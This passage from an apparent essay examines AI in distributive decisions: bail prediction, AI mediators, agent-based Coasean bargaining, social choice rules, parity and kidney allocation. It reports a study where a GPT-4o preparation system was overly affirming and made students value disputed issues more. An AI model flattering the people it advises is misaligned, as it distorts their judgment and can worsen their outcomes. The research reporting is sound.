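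In all these examples, someone could look at the forecast and then decide, but some systems remove that stage. Abramowicz (2006), in *Predictive Decisionmaking*, imagined a state that gives a driving licence to anyone who can buy car insurance below a certain price. The insurer has money at stake, so it will look for the best predictors of safe driving, and no official has to assess the applicant. The state still has to set the maximum price, which works like the detention threshold. Abramowicz thought such schemes could make decisions more consistent and harder to corrupt, but warned that, among other dangers, they could be biased and displace democratic deliberation.

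Critics call the modern version predictive optimisation, a term Tafani (2024), in *Do AI Systems Have Politics?*, takes from Angelina Wang, Sayash Kapoor, Solon Barocas and Arvind Narayanan. It means using machine learning to predict a person's future and basing decisions about that person on the prediction. Examples include rejecting a job applicant because of predicted productivity or giving a student a predicted grade instead of an exam.

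Tafani objects that the systems sort people into groups and assume that members of a group will behave alike, so a person can suffer for what similar people did. She also objects that the forecasts can be self-fulfilling. If police patrol an area because a model predicts crime there, they will make more arrests, and the next model will be trained on those arrests. (Models that select benefit claimants for fraud checks carry a similar risk.) Tafani also argues that such systems violate the rule of law, because people cannot know in advance which rule will apply to them and are not equal before it. She concludes that governments should ban the systems.

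She also says the systems do not work. That goes too far, at least for bail, where even the weaker tools beat chance. The usual reply to critics is that somebody has to make a forecast anyway, and people often do it worse.

Recht traces the evidence for this reply to the 1920s, when the sociologist Ernest Burgess gave Illinois prisoners one point for each of 21 favourable factors, such as having held a job. One of the 68 men with at least 16 points committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five. On a sample of 1,000 men, the method did at least as well as two prison psychiatrists. Burgess hoped it would make parole more liberal. However, only 51 percent of the men it marked as likely to violate parole did, so refusing parole to all of them would have kept nearly as many harmless men in prison as dangerous ones.

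The psychologist Paul Meehl collected many such comparisons from the 1950s on. Recht cites a later analysis of 136 predictions. The mechanical method was clearly better in 46 percent of them, about equal in 48 percent and clearly worse in under 6 percent. In another analysis, of 48 predictions, statistics did better in 52 percent and human judgment in 10 percent.

Recht argues that this result follows almost automatically from the way researchers keep score. Take a group of people whose recorded data are identical, and suppose that a share q of them will reoffend. A forecaster who sees only those data must give everyone in the group the same probability p. A common penalty is the squared gap between the forecast and what happened, counted as 1 for an offence and 0 otherwise. The average penalty is

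q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term on the right is zero when p equals q, so the best forecast is the group's own rate of reoffending. The second term stays the same whatever the forecast. A formula based on enough similar cases will come close to q, usually closer than a person working from memory and impressions.

A person can do better than a statistical prediction by noticing something the data omit. Meehl's example was a professor who goes to the cinema on 90 percent of Fridays but has just broken a leg. Angelova's best judges may have been good at spotting such exceptions. Meehl said we should check how often people are right when they claim to have spotted one, and most of the judges in that city were not right often enough.

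This is a good answer to anyone who defends human discretion as more accurate. It also weakens the complaint about judging individuals by their group, since a judge who relies on experience is generalising from earlier defendants too. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe a bail experiment in which a rule with only two factors best accounted for the decisions of 75.5 percent of participants.

Greater accuracy does not answer the rule-of-law objection. A person can obey a rule against missing court, but a 19-year-old cannot change the age that raises their risk score. Greater accuracy also does not add options. Recht quotes Wang and her co-authors' complaint that treating pretrial risk as a prediction problem does not help anyone discover better interventions. In Angelova's study, the judges who beat the algorithm were also much more likely to order substance abuse treatment or mental health counselling,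 which are not part of a choice between release and detention.

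## Finding bargains that leave every party better off

Forecasts of what each plan would do can also reveal trades that leave both sides better off. A negotiation over a single price doesn't allow such trades. In a bargaining game from *Who Should Know What?* (2026), a seller has a cost c, a buyer values the good at v, and they try to agree on a price p in between. The seller gains p − c and the buyer gains v − p. These always add up to v − c, so the price only determines how they split the gain.

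With two issues, the parties can do better. Suppose the farmers and the town also have to settle who gets the river's water in July and who controls the level of the reservoir. The July water is worth 6 million to the farmers and 2 million to the town, while control of the reservoir is worth 1 million to the farmers and 5 million to the town. If they split both issues evenly, each side gets 3.5 million. If the farmers take all the July water and the town takes the reservoir, the farmers get 6 million and the town gets 5 million, a joint gain of 4 million over the even split.

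To find a trade that leaves every party better off, somebody has to know what each side cares about most. An AI mediator might help with this part of the work.

### Adding a payment

Money can serve as the second issue. Plan E has the largest total of the five water plans, 13 million a year, but it costs the farmers 3 million. If the town pays them 8 million, the farmers end up with 5 million and the town with 8 million. Each side gets 5 million under Plan B, so the town does better than under that plan and the farmers do no worse. With a payment of 9 million, both sides do better.

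Similarly, a payment of 6.5 million makes E better than C for both sides, and a payment of 12 million makes it better than A for both. If the two sides can freely pay each other, they should agree on E and argue about the payment. Any payment between 3 and 16 million leaves both better off than no agreement, and the table doesn't show which payment is right.

An equal split would give each side 6.5 million. This seems neutral, but it depends on what each side would have if the talks failed. Suppose the town holds an old permit that would bring it 4 million a year without any agreement, while the farmers would still get nothing. An agreement now adds only 9 million to what the two sides would have anyway. Splitting that surplus equally gives the farmers 4.5 million and the town 4 + 4.5 = 8.5 million. In general, if S is the total and d₁ and d₂ are the disagreement points, the first party gets

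d₁ + (S − d₁ − d₂)/2.

(Nash's solution to the bargaining problem gives the same answer when money moves freely.)

The town never uses the permit, but holding it brings the town 2 million a year from the farmers. A mediator who follows the same even-handed procedure in both cases will preserve whatever advantage the law already gave either side. If the farmers think the town should never have had the permit, an equal split of the surplus does not answer their complaint.

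### AI mediators

Google DeepMind's Habermas Machine, from 2024, is the best-known early experiment with AI mediation. It looks for common ground in the opinions of people discussing social or political issues. It writes several candidate statements for the group and ranks them by predicting how much each participant would like them (Bergen and Kraus, 2026, *Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation*).

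The Habermas Machine produces a statement that people can endorse, but it did not distribute money, water or time with a child, so endorsing the statement did not require anyone to give up a share of anything. Farmers and townspeople might all accept a statement that the river should support both agriculture and growth. Plans A, B and C would all do that, but the farmers' gain ranges from 3 to 8 million depending on the plan. Agreeing on the statement could improve the mood of the talks, but the parties would still have to choose a plan.

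In *AI Mediators Regulate Emotion and Create Value in Disputes*, Hale and Gratch (2026) tested mediators on a dispute with something to divide. Each of 164 people played an online seller in a text chat with a buyer played by GPT-4o. The buyer had ordered a basketball jersey for a sick nephew, believed the wrong one had arrived, and wanted a refund. The seller thought the buyer had misread the listing. Each had posted a bad review of the other. They had to settle the refund, the two reviews and any apologies, and either side could walk away after eight messages.

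Fifty-five of the disputes had an AI mediator, 50 had a human mediator, and 59 had none. The human mediators were crowd workers, not trained professionals. The AI mediator used two models from 2025, a small one to decide when to step in and a larger one to write the messages.

Before the dispute, each seller divided 100 points among the four issues according to how much each mattered to them. The buyer always put 57 points on the refund, 16 on getting the seller's review removed, 14 on keeping its own review up and 13 on an apology. Each side scored the points for whatever it won, but both scored zero if either walked away. Sellers could earn a bonus for winning what they had said they cared about.

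Hale and Gratch call the scope for trades "integrative potential" (IP). They treat the buyer's and seller's points as two lists of numbers, b and s, and calculate

IP = 1 − (b · s) / (‖b‖ ‖s‖).

The product b · s multiplies the two sides' points on each issue and adds up the results, and the denominator adjusts for the size of the lists. IP is 0 if both sides care about the issues in the same proportions, and 1 if they care about entirely different issues. If the seller cared only about removing the buyer's review, IP would be about 0.77, and the buyer could give up the review, worth 14 points, for a refund worth 57. If the seller had the average preferences that Hale and Gratch report, IP would be only about 0.08, since that seller also cares most about the refund.

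The AI mediator calmed the sellers somewhat. A language model rated the emotions in their messages on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average for negative emotions fell from 0.24 to 0.18 after the AI mediator stepped in. It did not fall significantly with human mediators. The average for positive emotions rose from 0.09 to 0.14 after the AI's messages, but the three groups did not differ significantly on this measure. The ratings are rough, as they agreed moderately well with human readers on anger and compassion but hardly at all on fear.

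The evidence on joint gains is weaker. Hale and Gratch tested whether the AI mediator's advantage over the human one grew as integrative potential rose. It did for the seller's points, with a p-value of 0.04. (A p-value is the chance of seeing a pattern at least this strong if there were no real effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05.) The p-value was a marginal 0.056 for the two sides' joint points and 0.16 for the buyer's. The comparison excluded the disputes without a mediator, so it cannot show that an AI mediator creates more joint gain than no mediator.

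One side walked away without a deal in 47 percent of the disputes with an AI mediator, 54 percent of those with no mediator and 58 percent of those with a human mediator. These differences could easily be due to chance.

The most convincing result is that the AI mediator suggested a trade at 38 percent of its opportunities to speak, compared with 7 percent for the human mediators. In one message it suggested either a full refund if the buyer paid to return the jersey, or a partial refund if the buyer kept it and both sides updated their reviews. One of the human mediators wrote only that both sides would have to compromise. A professional would probably do better than that, so the experiment mainly suggests that AI can beat an untrained stranger at proposing trades.

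### Preparing for a deal and making one

Hale and Gratch's mediators could see both sides' points, but real mediators have to ask for this information and often don't. Bergen and Kraus cite a survey of over 1,000 mediators in which 34 percent skipped substantive discussions with the parties before the first session in civil cases, and 61 percent did so in family cases.

Bergen and Kraus built a GPT-4o system for these preparatory talks. In their first study, 38 students prepared for a dispute with two fictional roommates about chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty spent eight to ten minutes with the system, and the other eighteen spent the same time with a professional mediator. Trust in the mediator and confidence in a good outcome rose by similar amounts in both groups. The system estimated what the students wanted more accurately, with a typical error of 0.61 compared with 0.95 for the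 mediators.

However, the system was too agreeable. About 37 percent of its messages contained affirmation, roughly twice the mediators' rate. Students who talked to it rated the disputed issues as slightly more important than before, while those who talked to a mediator rated them as less important. This could make a deal harder, because a trade requires each side to care less about something. In a second study, with 22 students, the researchers told the system to push back more. Only 17 percent of its messages then contained affirmation, and the students' trust in it no longer rose significantly. The students did not go on to negotiate in either study, so the results do not show whether the preparation leads to better deals.

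*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) measured deals in a trading game. In groups of three, 243 people traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to different players. Each person played one game with an AI adviser that suggested moves, one with a coach that commented on the player's own moves, and one with a delegate that could make moves without the player's approval. The same model powered all three, and players could ignore it.

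In an earlier experiment, groups without AI achieved 54 percent of the largest possible joint gain. Access to the delegate raised this by about 8 percentage points, while the adviser and the coach made almost no difference. The evidence for the delegate's benefit is only suggestive, because the p-value rose from 0.03 to 0.10 when the researchers corrected for testing three kinds of help.

Accepted offers that players made with the adviser's help created about 20 percent more joint gain than those they made alone. But players used the adviser for only 55 percent of their offers and changed 29 percent of its suggestions, more often to make the trade smaller than larger. Only 30 percent of players who consulted the coach changed their offer afterwards. Time pressure may have been part of the problem, since players had 60 seconds per turn and the AI took about ten seconds to respond. Zhu and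 colleagues also point out that the cautious, equal swaps people like can build trust, which has little value in a short game with strangers. Players still preferred the adviser to the delegate, by 44 to 19 percent.

Zhu's team found no sign that delegates exploited players who did without them. In delegate games, players who made all their own offers gained slightly more than those who used the delegate, though this may be because they were better players.

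Other studies measure whether a group agrees. Liu, Sarrafzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *PROMEDIATE*, scored AI mediators by how much consensus rose among simulated negotiators. Liu, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to GUIDE the Group*, had groups of three people divide real money under rules that gave them unequal bargaining power and prevented an even split. 85 percent of the groups agreed on a valid division with one AI facilitator and 77 percent with another, a difference that could be due to chance. The study included no groups without a facilitator.

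The agreement rate is a poor measure of success in distributive decisions, because a mediator can raise it either by finding a trade that both sides like or by persuading the weaker side to give in. To tell these apart, researchers need to report what each party got and what it would have had without a deal.

### Coasean bargaining

The economist Ronald Coase argued that people could settle many conflicts through private deals if bargaining took little time or money. A factory could pay its neighbours to put up with smoke, or the neighbours could pay the factory to stop, depending on which side cared more.

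If the farmers can veto Plan E, the town will pay them at least 3 million for their consent. If the town has the right to go ahead without asking, the farmers could offer it money to stop, but stopping is worth only 3 million to them and would cost the town 16 million. Plan E goes ahead either way, but the farmers at least break even if they have a veto and lose 3 million if they don't.

People rarely make such deals because the transaction costs (the costs of finding everyone affected, agreeing on terms and enforcing them) are too high. In *Coasean Bargaining at Scale*, Krier argues that personal AI agents could remove most of these costs. (Krier works on policy at Google DeepMind but wrote the essay in a personal capacity.) For example, a delivery truck's agent would learn that a family along its route has a child with asthma and charges a high price for diesel fumes. It would pay the residents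 a fee or choose another route. The agents of ten thousand people living near a factory could instantly form a coalition and name a joint price for accepting more emissions.

The state would still define rights, run courts and prohibit some deals. Krier would give everyone an equal vote, regardless of wealth, on questions such as the character of a neighbourhood. In a programme thesis for the British research agency ARIA, Obadia (2026) likewise describes a future in which AI agents negotiate for everyone, and says AI is already collapsing transaction costs.

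Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues are more cautious in *The Coasean Singularity?*. They expect agents to make searching and negotiating easier, and to make some better market rules practical. For instance, some matching systems work well only if people rank a huge number of options. Few people would do that by hand, but an agent could do it from a written description of what they want. Easy access to agents also causes congestion, as when employers receive more AI-written job applications than they can screen. The chapter does not settle who would gain from easier bargaining. It is also mainly about markets, where a customer who dislikes an offer can often go elsewhere, unlike a farmer who depends on a particular river.

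### Bluffing and holding out

Suppose Plan E would cost the farmers either 3 million or 12 million, and only they know which. The town gains 16 million from the plan and considers the two possibilities equally likely. If it offers slightly more than 12 million, the farmers will always accept, and the town will keep almost 4 million. If it offers slightly more than 3 million, the farmers will accept only when their loss is small. The town will keep almost 13 million half the time, or about 6.5 million on average. The town does better with the low offer, so it will choose that one, and half the time the farmers will refuse even though a higher offer would have left both sides better off.

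A mediator could rescue this deal by proposing a payment of 14 million, which suits both sides whatever the farmers' loss is. But if the town's gain is also secret, and might be smaller than the farmers' loss, no fixed payment works in every case. Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that no set of rules can fully solve this problem. *Constitutional governance for societies of AI agents in the built environment* (2026) summarises their theorem as showing that no mechanism for trade between two parties with private information can be efficient, balance its budget and leave both sides willing to take part. A procedure that makes every worthwhile deal happen must therefore sometimes force a loss on somebody or need money from outside.

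Cheaper negotiation does not remove the obstacle to a deal, which is each side's incentive to lie. An AI agent can work out a profitable bluff too. AI could help by making the information less private. If a model can estimate the farmers' losses from soil records and satellite images, the farmers have less room to exaggerate. But the town could use the same estimate to offer them the least they would accept.

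Negotiators can still come close to the perfect outcome that the theorem rules out. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) ran 9,840 negotiations between AI agents in which only the buyer had private information about demand for a product. The agents reached a deal 98.9 percent of the time and captured 95.4 percent of the possible gain, before subtracting losses from delay. They took about three rounds on average, compared with 1.25 in the theoretical benchmark. Under the study's assumptions about how much value is lost by waiting, the delay used up 21 to 34 percent of the possible gain.

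Bargains are also harder to reach when more people are involved, because anyone whose consent is essential can hold out for a very large payment. Krier suggests that homeowners facing a developer could form a bargaining club. Each would privately enter the lowest payment they would accept into software, which would turn these figures into a single offer, and everyone would receive the same amount. Krier argues that nobody would then gain by overstating their minimum.

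This does not quite work if everyone has to agree. Suppose nine owners would accept $10,000 each and the tenth would need $50,000. The common payment has to be at least $50,000 each, or $500,000 in total. A project worth $300,000 to the developer would fail, although the owners' losses add up to only $140,000. The tenth owner also has a reason to exaggerate, because the highest claim sets the payment. If the club can overrule the tenth owner, the project can go ahead, but that owner loses. Krier would also charge people a fee based on the price they claim. That would discourage bluffing but also penalise people who really care that much.

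### Unequal agents

In Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026), 69 of the company's employees let AI agents buy and sell their belongings. Two of the four runs randomly assigned each person an agent that used either Claude Opus 4.5 or the weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. For the same item, Opus got $2.68 more as a seller and paid $2.45 less as a buyer, with a median price of $12. Opus sold one broken bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

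The employees did not seem to notice the difference. They rated the two models' deals as equally fair, and of the 28 people who had Haiku in one run and the other model in another, 11 preferred their results with Haiku. The participants were volunteers at one company trading small items, but the finding is troubling because people who don't know they got a bad deal won't complain or switch agents.

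In *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025), buyers with weaker agents paid about 2 percent more. In 19 percent of negotiations, the weaker models in Liang and Xu's experiment accepted contracts that lost money for one side, while the strongest models never did. An automatic check could catch those contracts, but not ones that were merely unfavourable.

The division of the gain depended on more than the models' capability. When the models negotiated against copies of themselves, buyers received an average of 40 percent of the gain with OpenAI's models and 70 percent with Alibaba's. The level of patience each agent was instructed to show mattered most, accounting for 90 percent of the variation in shares that the experiment produced. A patient agent can turn down an offer and wait for a better one, but an agent that faithfully represents a farmer who needs cash this month cannot wait as long.

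Krier proposes that governments or charities provide basic agents to people who cannot afford them, much as courts provide public defenders. Krier also notes that a billionaire's phone is no better than anyone else's, but that comparison may not hold for negotiation. Shahidi and colleagues point out that an agent's performance could depend on how much computing power it uses, in which case its price might rise with the stakes. *The Agentic Web Requires New Normative Infrastructure* (2026) mentions another proposal, to certify agents so that each deals only with others of similar ability.

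Even if the same model represented both sides and they split the surplus equally, the town with the old permit would still get 8.5 million and the farmers 4.5 million.

### People outside the deal

The bargain that gave the farmers 5 million and the town 8 million can leave one of the town's two districts worse off. Plan E brings the hillside 17 million and costs the riverside 1 million. If the districts share the payment to the farmers equally, the hillside ends up with 13 million and the riverside loses 5 million. The farmers and the town's negotiator could still both truthfully say that their side had gained.

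Krier's answer is to give the riverside residents their own agents. This is an advantage of easier bargaining, since people with small individual losses seldom organise. But Coase accepted that private bargaining breaks down when very many parties affect one another. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) discusses such a case, in which each firm that automates jobs reduces demand for every other firm's products. The firms cannot make a binding agreement to automate less, partly because none of them can observe or verify how much its rivals are automating. Agents could connect a thousand firms, but they would still need a way to check how much each firm was automating.

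Some affected parties can't instruct an agent. Somebody alive today would have to decide what an agent should ask for on behalf of the people who will live by the river in fifty years. Somebody would also have to decide, before the bargaining started, who counts as affected.

### Broken promises and refusals

The town builds the new pumps once, but it owes the farmers 8 million every year. After a few years, a new council could stop paying and keep the water. The farmers would then be 3 million worse off, and Plan E would be a Kaldor-Hicks improvement in which the winners did not compensate the losers. Using AI agents does not by itself make such promises more reliable. According to *Commitment To Cooperation With Self-Negotiated Contracts* (2026), an agent's assurances are cheap talk, in part because its owner can shut it down at any time and it may have no lasting reputation to protect.

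Krier proposes automated escrow, in which a third party holds the money until both sides have done what they agreed, with courts as a backstop. That could work between a trucking company and a street of residents. Krier concedes that governments are harder to bind, because no outside authority can enforce a contract against them. A legislature that promises to compensate the losers from a tax law can repeal the compensation the following year. Paying the whole sum in advance would avoid the problem, if the winners can raise the money.

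Prices also depend on what people can afford. If the residents of the street have a right to clean air, the truck's operator has to pay the family of the child with asthma. If truck operators have a right to use the street, the family has to pay them to stay away, and a poor family could offer very little, even though the child would be just as ill. Krier acknowledges this with the example of a poor farmer who sells pollution rights cheaply because he needs the cash. Krier also notes that people usually demand far more to give up a right than they would pay to acquire it. For these reasons, Krier thinks existing law should set the starting rights and democratic politics should change them where necessary.

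People refuse to sell some things, and the law forbids them to sell others. Two families can swap kidney donors, but most countries forbid either family to buy a kidney. One parent might accept less time with a child in return for more money, while another might find the offer insulting. Suppose Plan E would flood land where three farming families have relatives buried, and the families refuse every payment. Even a better negotiator could not find a price they would accept, so the authority has to give up the plan or impose it on them.

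## Why the figures do not settle who should lose

Suppose the town will not pay the farmers anything, so the river authority has to choose one of the five plans as it stands. Suppose also that every figure in the original two-column table is correct. The authority still needs a rule for choosing a plan from the ten figures, and several reasonable rules lead to different plans.

### Three rules, three plans

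The table adds two columns to the original figures, which are in millions of dollars a year.

| Plan | Farmers | Town | Total | Smaller gain | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 2 | 10 | 2 | 16 |
| B | 5 | 5 | 10 | 5 | 25 |
| C | 3 | 9 | 12 | 3 | 27 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 8 | 4 | 16 |
| E | −3 | 16 | 13 | −3 | excluded |

Plan E has the largest total. The maximin rule, associated with the philosopher John Rawls, picks B, the plan whose worse-off party does best. The Nash rule, from Nash's solution to the bargaining problem, picks the plan with the largest product of the two gains. That is C, with 27, against 25 for B and 16 for A. The rule excludes E because the farmers would do better with no agreement.

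Adding up the gains assumes that a million dollars matters as much to the farmers as to the town. To drop that assumption, the authority could give the farmers' gains and losses a distributive weight, w, and leave the town's at 1. E then wins if w is below about 1.17, C wins between 1.17 and 1.4, and A wins above 1.4. B never wins, because it beats A only if w is below 1 and beats C only if w is above 2. A program that adds up weighted gains will therefore never recommend B, although B is on the Pareto frontier and is the maximin choice.

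To apply maximin, the authority must compare how well off people are, but the table shows only what they gain or lose. Suppose the farmers already have 20 million a year and the town has 1 million. Plan E would leave each side with 17 million, while B would leave the farmers with 25 million and the town with 6 million. Under maximin, the authority would pick E based on these totals. If the farmers instead have 1 million and the town has 20 million, it would pick A.

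The Nash rule doesn't require either comparison. Counting the farmers' gains one and a half times multiplies every product by 1.5, so C still wins. This is convenient if nobody can agree on how much a dollar matters to a farmer, but it also means that good evidence that the farmers are poor can't change the result. The disagreement point does affect the result. If the farmers had an old permit worth 2 million a year without a deal, their gains from A, B and C would fall to 6, 3 and 1. The products would be 12, 15 and 9, and B would win.

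A computer can apply all three rules instantly. But the farmers lose 3 million, gain 3 million or gain 5 million depending on the rule, and the figures don't determine which rule to use.

### Arrow's theorem

The authority might try to avoid comparing people's gains by asking each group only to rank the plans. The economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this cannot work in general. If there are at least three options and at least two people, no rule for combining their rankings meets all of these conditions:

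- It gives a complete ranking without cycles, whatever rankings people hold.
- If everyone prefers one option to another, it ranks that option higher.
- Its ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- No single person's preferences always prevail.

Majority voting violates the first condition, as the authority's board showed when it preferred A to B, B to C, and C to A. A points system avoids cycles but violates the third condition. Suppose the farmers, the hillside and the riverside each give a plan one point for every plan they rank below it. If the list contains only A, B and C, each plan gets 3 points. If it contains all five plans, B gets 7 points, A, D and E get 6 each, and C gets 5. Adding D and E therefore puts B ahead of A and C, although nobody has changed how they rank those three.

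The theorem applies to parliaments and committees as much as to AI. It also depends on the rule receiving only rankings. A ranking shows that the hillside prefers E to D, but not that the difference is 16 million dollars. In 1970 the economist Amartya Sen showed that rules that use more information can satisfy suitable versions of Arrow's conditions. Adding up gains does so if we can compare the sizes of different people's gains, and maximin does so if we can compare how well off people are.

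Somebody has to compare the winners' gains with the losers' losses, and more data may not help much. Villiger (2026), in *AI-assisted rational decision-making*, points out that numbers for two people's welfare can't be compared unless their scales share at least two fixed points. Celsius and Fahrenheit do, since water freezes at 0°C and 32°F and boils at 100°C and 212°F. Villiger thinks no such points exist for welfare. An authority that treats equal sums of money as equal gains in welfare is making a value judgement, even if its figures look like measurements.

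### Options on a par

Some philosophers think that even one person with perfect information may be unable to rank two options. In *The Possibility of Parity* (2002), Ruth Chang argued that two options can be comparable even though neither is better and they are not equally good. She called such options "on a par".

The usual way to test whether two options are equal is to improve one of them slightly. Suppose you are choosing between becoming a doctor and becoming a philosopher, and neither career seems better. If they were equal, an extra $100 a year for the doctor would make medicine the better choice. Most people would still be undecided, which suggests that the careers weren't equal in the first place.

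Goodman (2021), in *Hard Choices and Hard Limits for Artificial Intelligence*, used Chang's idea to argue that some choices are beyond AI. The argument goes roughly as follows:

1. Some options are on a par.
2. A function that scores options cannot represent this, because any two scores are either different or equal.
3. Machine learning needs such a function.
4. Only human agency can resolve choices between options on a par, so AI decision-making has limits in principle.

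Not everyone accepts that parity exists. Villiger lists three other explanations of hard choices: we may lack some relevant fact, words such as "better" may be vague, or the values involved may not be comparable at all. If missing facts are the problem, a better forecast might solve it.

It is also unclear how far parity applies to distributive decisions. *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2021) extends parity from a single chooser to groups of stakeholders, but people who disagree may each have a firm ranking. The farmers, for example, clearly prefer A, and the town clearly prefers E. Parity better describes an official who wants to be fair to both sides, can't say whether B or C is better, and still can't say after B improves by $10,000.

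It takes several scores to represent that official's view. Wang (2026), in *AI Agents and Hard Choices*, suggests giving a system several scoring models, each with a different but acceptable set of weights. If all the models agree, the system has a preference. If they disagree, it reports a hard choice. Suppose any weight on the farmers between 1 and 1.5 is acceptable, and one model uses 1 while another uses 1.5. Both models rank B above D. The first ranks C above A, by 12 to 10, but the second ranks A above C, by 14 to 13.5. Adding $10,000 to either plan doesn't change these rankings, so the choice between A and C passes the small-improvement test.

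Wang hasn't built such a system, and someone would have to set the acceptable range. But the idea shows that a machine made of scoring functions could represent something very like parity. A search for the Pareto frontier is less useful here because it returns any two options that each do better than the other in some respect. Wang notes that these could include preventing the Holocaust and eating a piece of cake.

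Goodman wrote before ChatGPT, and the claim that AI needs a scoring function fits language models less well. Training uses a score, but Wang argues that a model giving advice is predicting text, not pursuing aims of its own. A language model can easily produce an explanation of why a choice is hard, but Wang doubts that it could reliably distinguish parity from a tie or from uncertainty, partly because people's recorded choices seldom reveal the difference. Villiger gives the example of someone for whom tennis and football are on a par. If that person commits to tennis, their later choices look just like those of someone who always preferred it.

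The argument is weakest where it moves from parity to the need for a human decision. In Chang's view, a person facing two careers on a par can commit to one and so create a new reason for choosing it. Wang agrees that current AI cannot revise its own aims in this way, and is unsure whether we should want it to. But a person who commits to a career lives with the result, whereas an official who commits the county to farming is mostly committing other people. The town's residents would get 4 million less under B than under C, and the official's commitment gives them no new reason to accept that. A lottery between B and C, which a computer can run, might be fairer.

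Chang would have a machine stop at a hard choice and wait for a person. That is impractical for a self-driving car, as Wang says, but people writing a ranking formula or choosing a river plan have plenty of time to do it. The argument from parity is a good reason not to hide a hard choice behind a score, but it doesn't show that an official's decision would be better than the result of a fair lottery.

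### Learning the weights from people

The figures don't include the weights, but perhaps the public could supply them. Researchers could present people with many hypothetical choices, estimate the weights from their answers, and program a computer to apply them. Much of this research is about kidney allocation, because someone has to write rules for that anyway.

The United States took about a decade to revise its rules for allocating kidneys from deceased donors, as David Robinson describes in *Voices in the Code* (2022). An early proposal relied heavily on how many years of life a transplant would add, and critics objected that it would disadvantage older patients. The compromise that took effect in 2014 gives priority for the best fifth of kidneys to the fifth of patients expected to survive longest, and relies more on waiting time for the rest. For livers, Wang describes researchers who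 simulated hundreds of policies, plotted the trade-off between deaths and regional differences in access, and left the choice to policymakers.

Kidney exchanges, in which patients swap willing but incompatible donors, use algorithms to find the best set of swaps. Freedman, Schaich Borg and colleagues write in *Adapting a kidney exchange algorithm to align with human values* (2020) that committees often set the priorities in these algorithms ad hoc, and that the resulting formulas can be opaque. The researchers tried to learn the priorities from the public instead.

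The researchers first asked 100 people which facts about a patient should and should not count. The most common suggestions were age, behaviour that affects health, and general health. They then described eight imaginary patients. Each was 30 or 70 years old, had one alcoholic drink a month or five a day before diagnosis, and either had no other major health problem or had skin cancer in remission. Another 289 people chose between the two patients in every possible pair.

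To turn these choices into weights, the team gave each type of patient a score, p, chosen so that the probability of people preferring patient i to patient j was close to

pᵢ / (pᵢ + pⱼ).

The 30-year-old light drinker with no other problem scored 1, and an otherwise identical patient with skin cancer in remission scored 0.236. The formula therefore predicts that about 81 percent of people (1/1.236) would choose the healthier patient. Freedman and colleagues warn that the difference in scores doesn't make saving that patient more than four times as important. The scores measure how often people prefer one patient to another, but not how much either patient would lose.

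The program used the scores only to break ties between sets of swaps that gave kidneys to the same number of patients. In simulations of five years of matching, it matched about 62 percent of patients with or without the scores, but with them it matched the most favoured type of patient nearly twice as often as the least favoured, a 70-year-old heavy drinker with skin cancer in remission. Nearly all the change affected patients and donors with hard-to-match blood types. The researchers called the work a proof of concept and advised against using their weights in a real exchange.

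The method works only if people's answers reflect settled views, but they may not. *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (2024) found that answers about kidney allocation can be unstable, so a program may learn a weight people would not endorse on another day. *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025) adds that if a model misrepresents individuals, combining their modelled preferences will not represent the group either.

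*Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022) describes DeepMind experiments that used AI to search for a complete sharing rule. Groups of four played an online investment game in which they decided how much of their money to put into a common fund, which grew before a rule divided it among them. In the unequal games, one player started with more money than the other three. The researchers trained an AI system on simulated players to find a rule that would win votes. The rule it found largely rewarded people for the share of their own money they had contributed, so poorer players could do well and free riders got little. Most real players preferred it to the standard rules the researchers tested.

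This experiment was an early sign that AI could design a popular way of dividing money. But the players were voting on small sums in a game, and three of the four started with less, so a rule could win by favouring them over the richest player. The experiment tested whether a rule was popular, not whether the person who lost the vote had a fair complaint.

### The choices language models make

A language model will divide goods or choose between patients without any survey. Several studies have compared these choices with people's, although most of the models they tested are now old.

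Hosseini and Khanna (2025), in *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models*, asked four models from 2024 to divide goods fairly among people who valued them differently. In one problem, only one division left everyone equally satisfied. People proposed it 33 percent of the time, GPT-4o proposed it once in 100 attempts, and the other models never did. But GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet usually chose the equal division when given a short list of options that included it. The models often gave out goods one at a time to whoever valued them highly, and they made arithmetic mistakes. Part of the gap between people and models probably arose because the models failed to find the equal division, and that failure is weak evidence of what they would favour once they saw it.

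Better reasoning hasn't closed the gap between models and people on a related task. In *Fair Like Us?*, Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) used answers from 150 people who had imagined being one of four pirates dividing treasure. Some said whether their share was acceptable, and others said whether they would swap it for another pirate's. Seven models matched individual people's answers 55 to 67 percent of the time. The recent GPT-5.6-Terra matched 61 percent of answers, less than Phi-4, a much smaller and older model. No model that gives one answer to each question could match everyone, because people disagreed.

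The models were also stricter than the people about fairness. When a share met only a relaxed standard of fairness, people accepted it about half the time, while the most advanced models almost never did. A model that strict, negotiating for the farmers, might reject a plan they would have been content with. But when a swap would help both sides, the models made it more than 80 percent of the time, and people less than half the time. Most models never made a swap that helped someone else at their own expense, although some people did.

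In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, 2026), models from 2024 and 2025 chose between pairs of kidney patients. Their choices usually matched people's when one patient was better placed in every respect, but often differed when the choice required a trade-off. Two DeepSeek models always chose the younger patient, regardless of drinking or health. Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 always chose the lighter drinker. People generally cared more about age than drinking, but sometimes chose an older patient over a young heavy drinker with cancer.

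The models' answers also showed less disagreement than people's did. In one set of questions, 17 percent of people's answers went against the majority, while the share for each model was between 0.2 and 6 percent. When the researchers offered a coin toss as a third option, people chose it much more often than the models did. This gives less reason to expect language models, at least of that generation, to point out hard choices unprompted.

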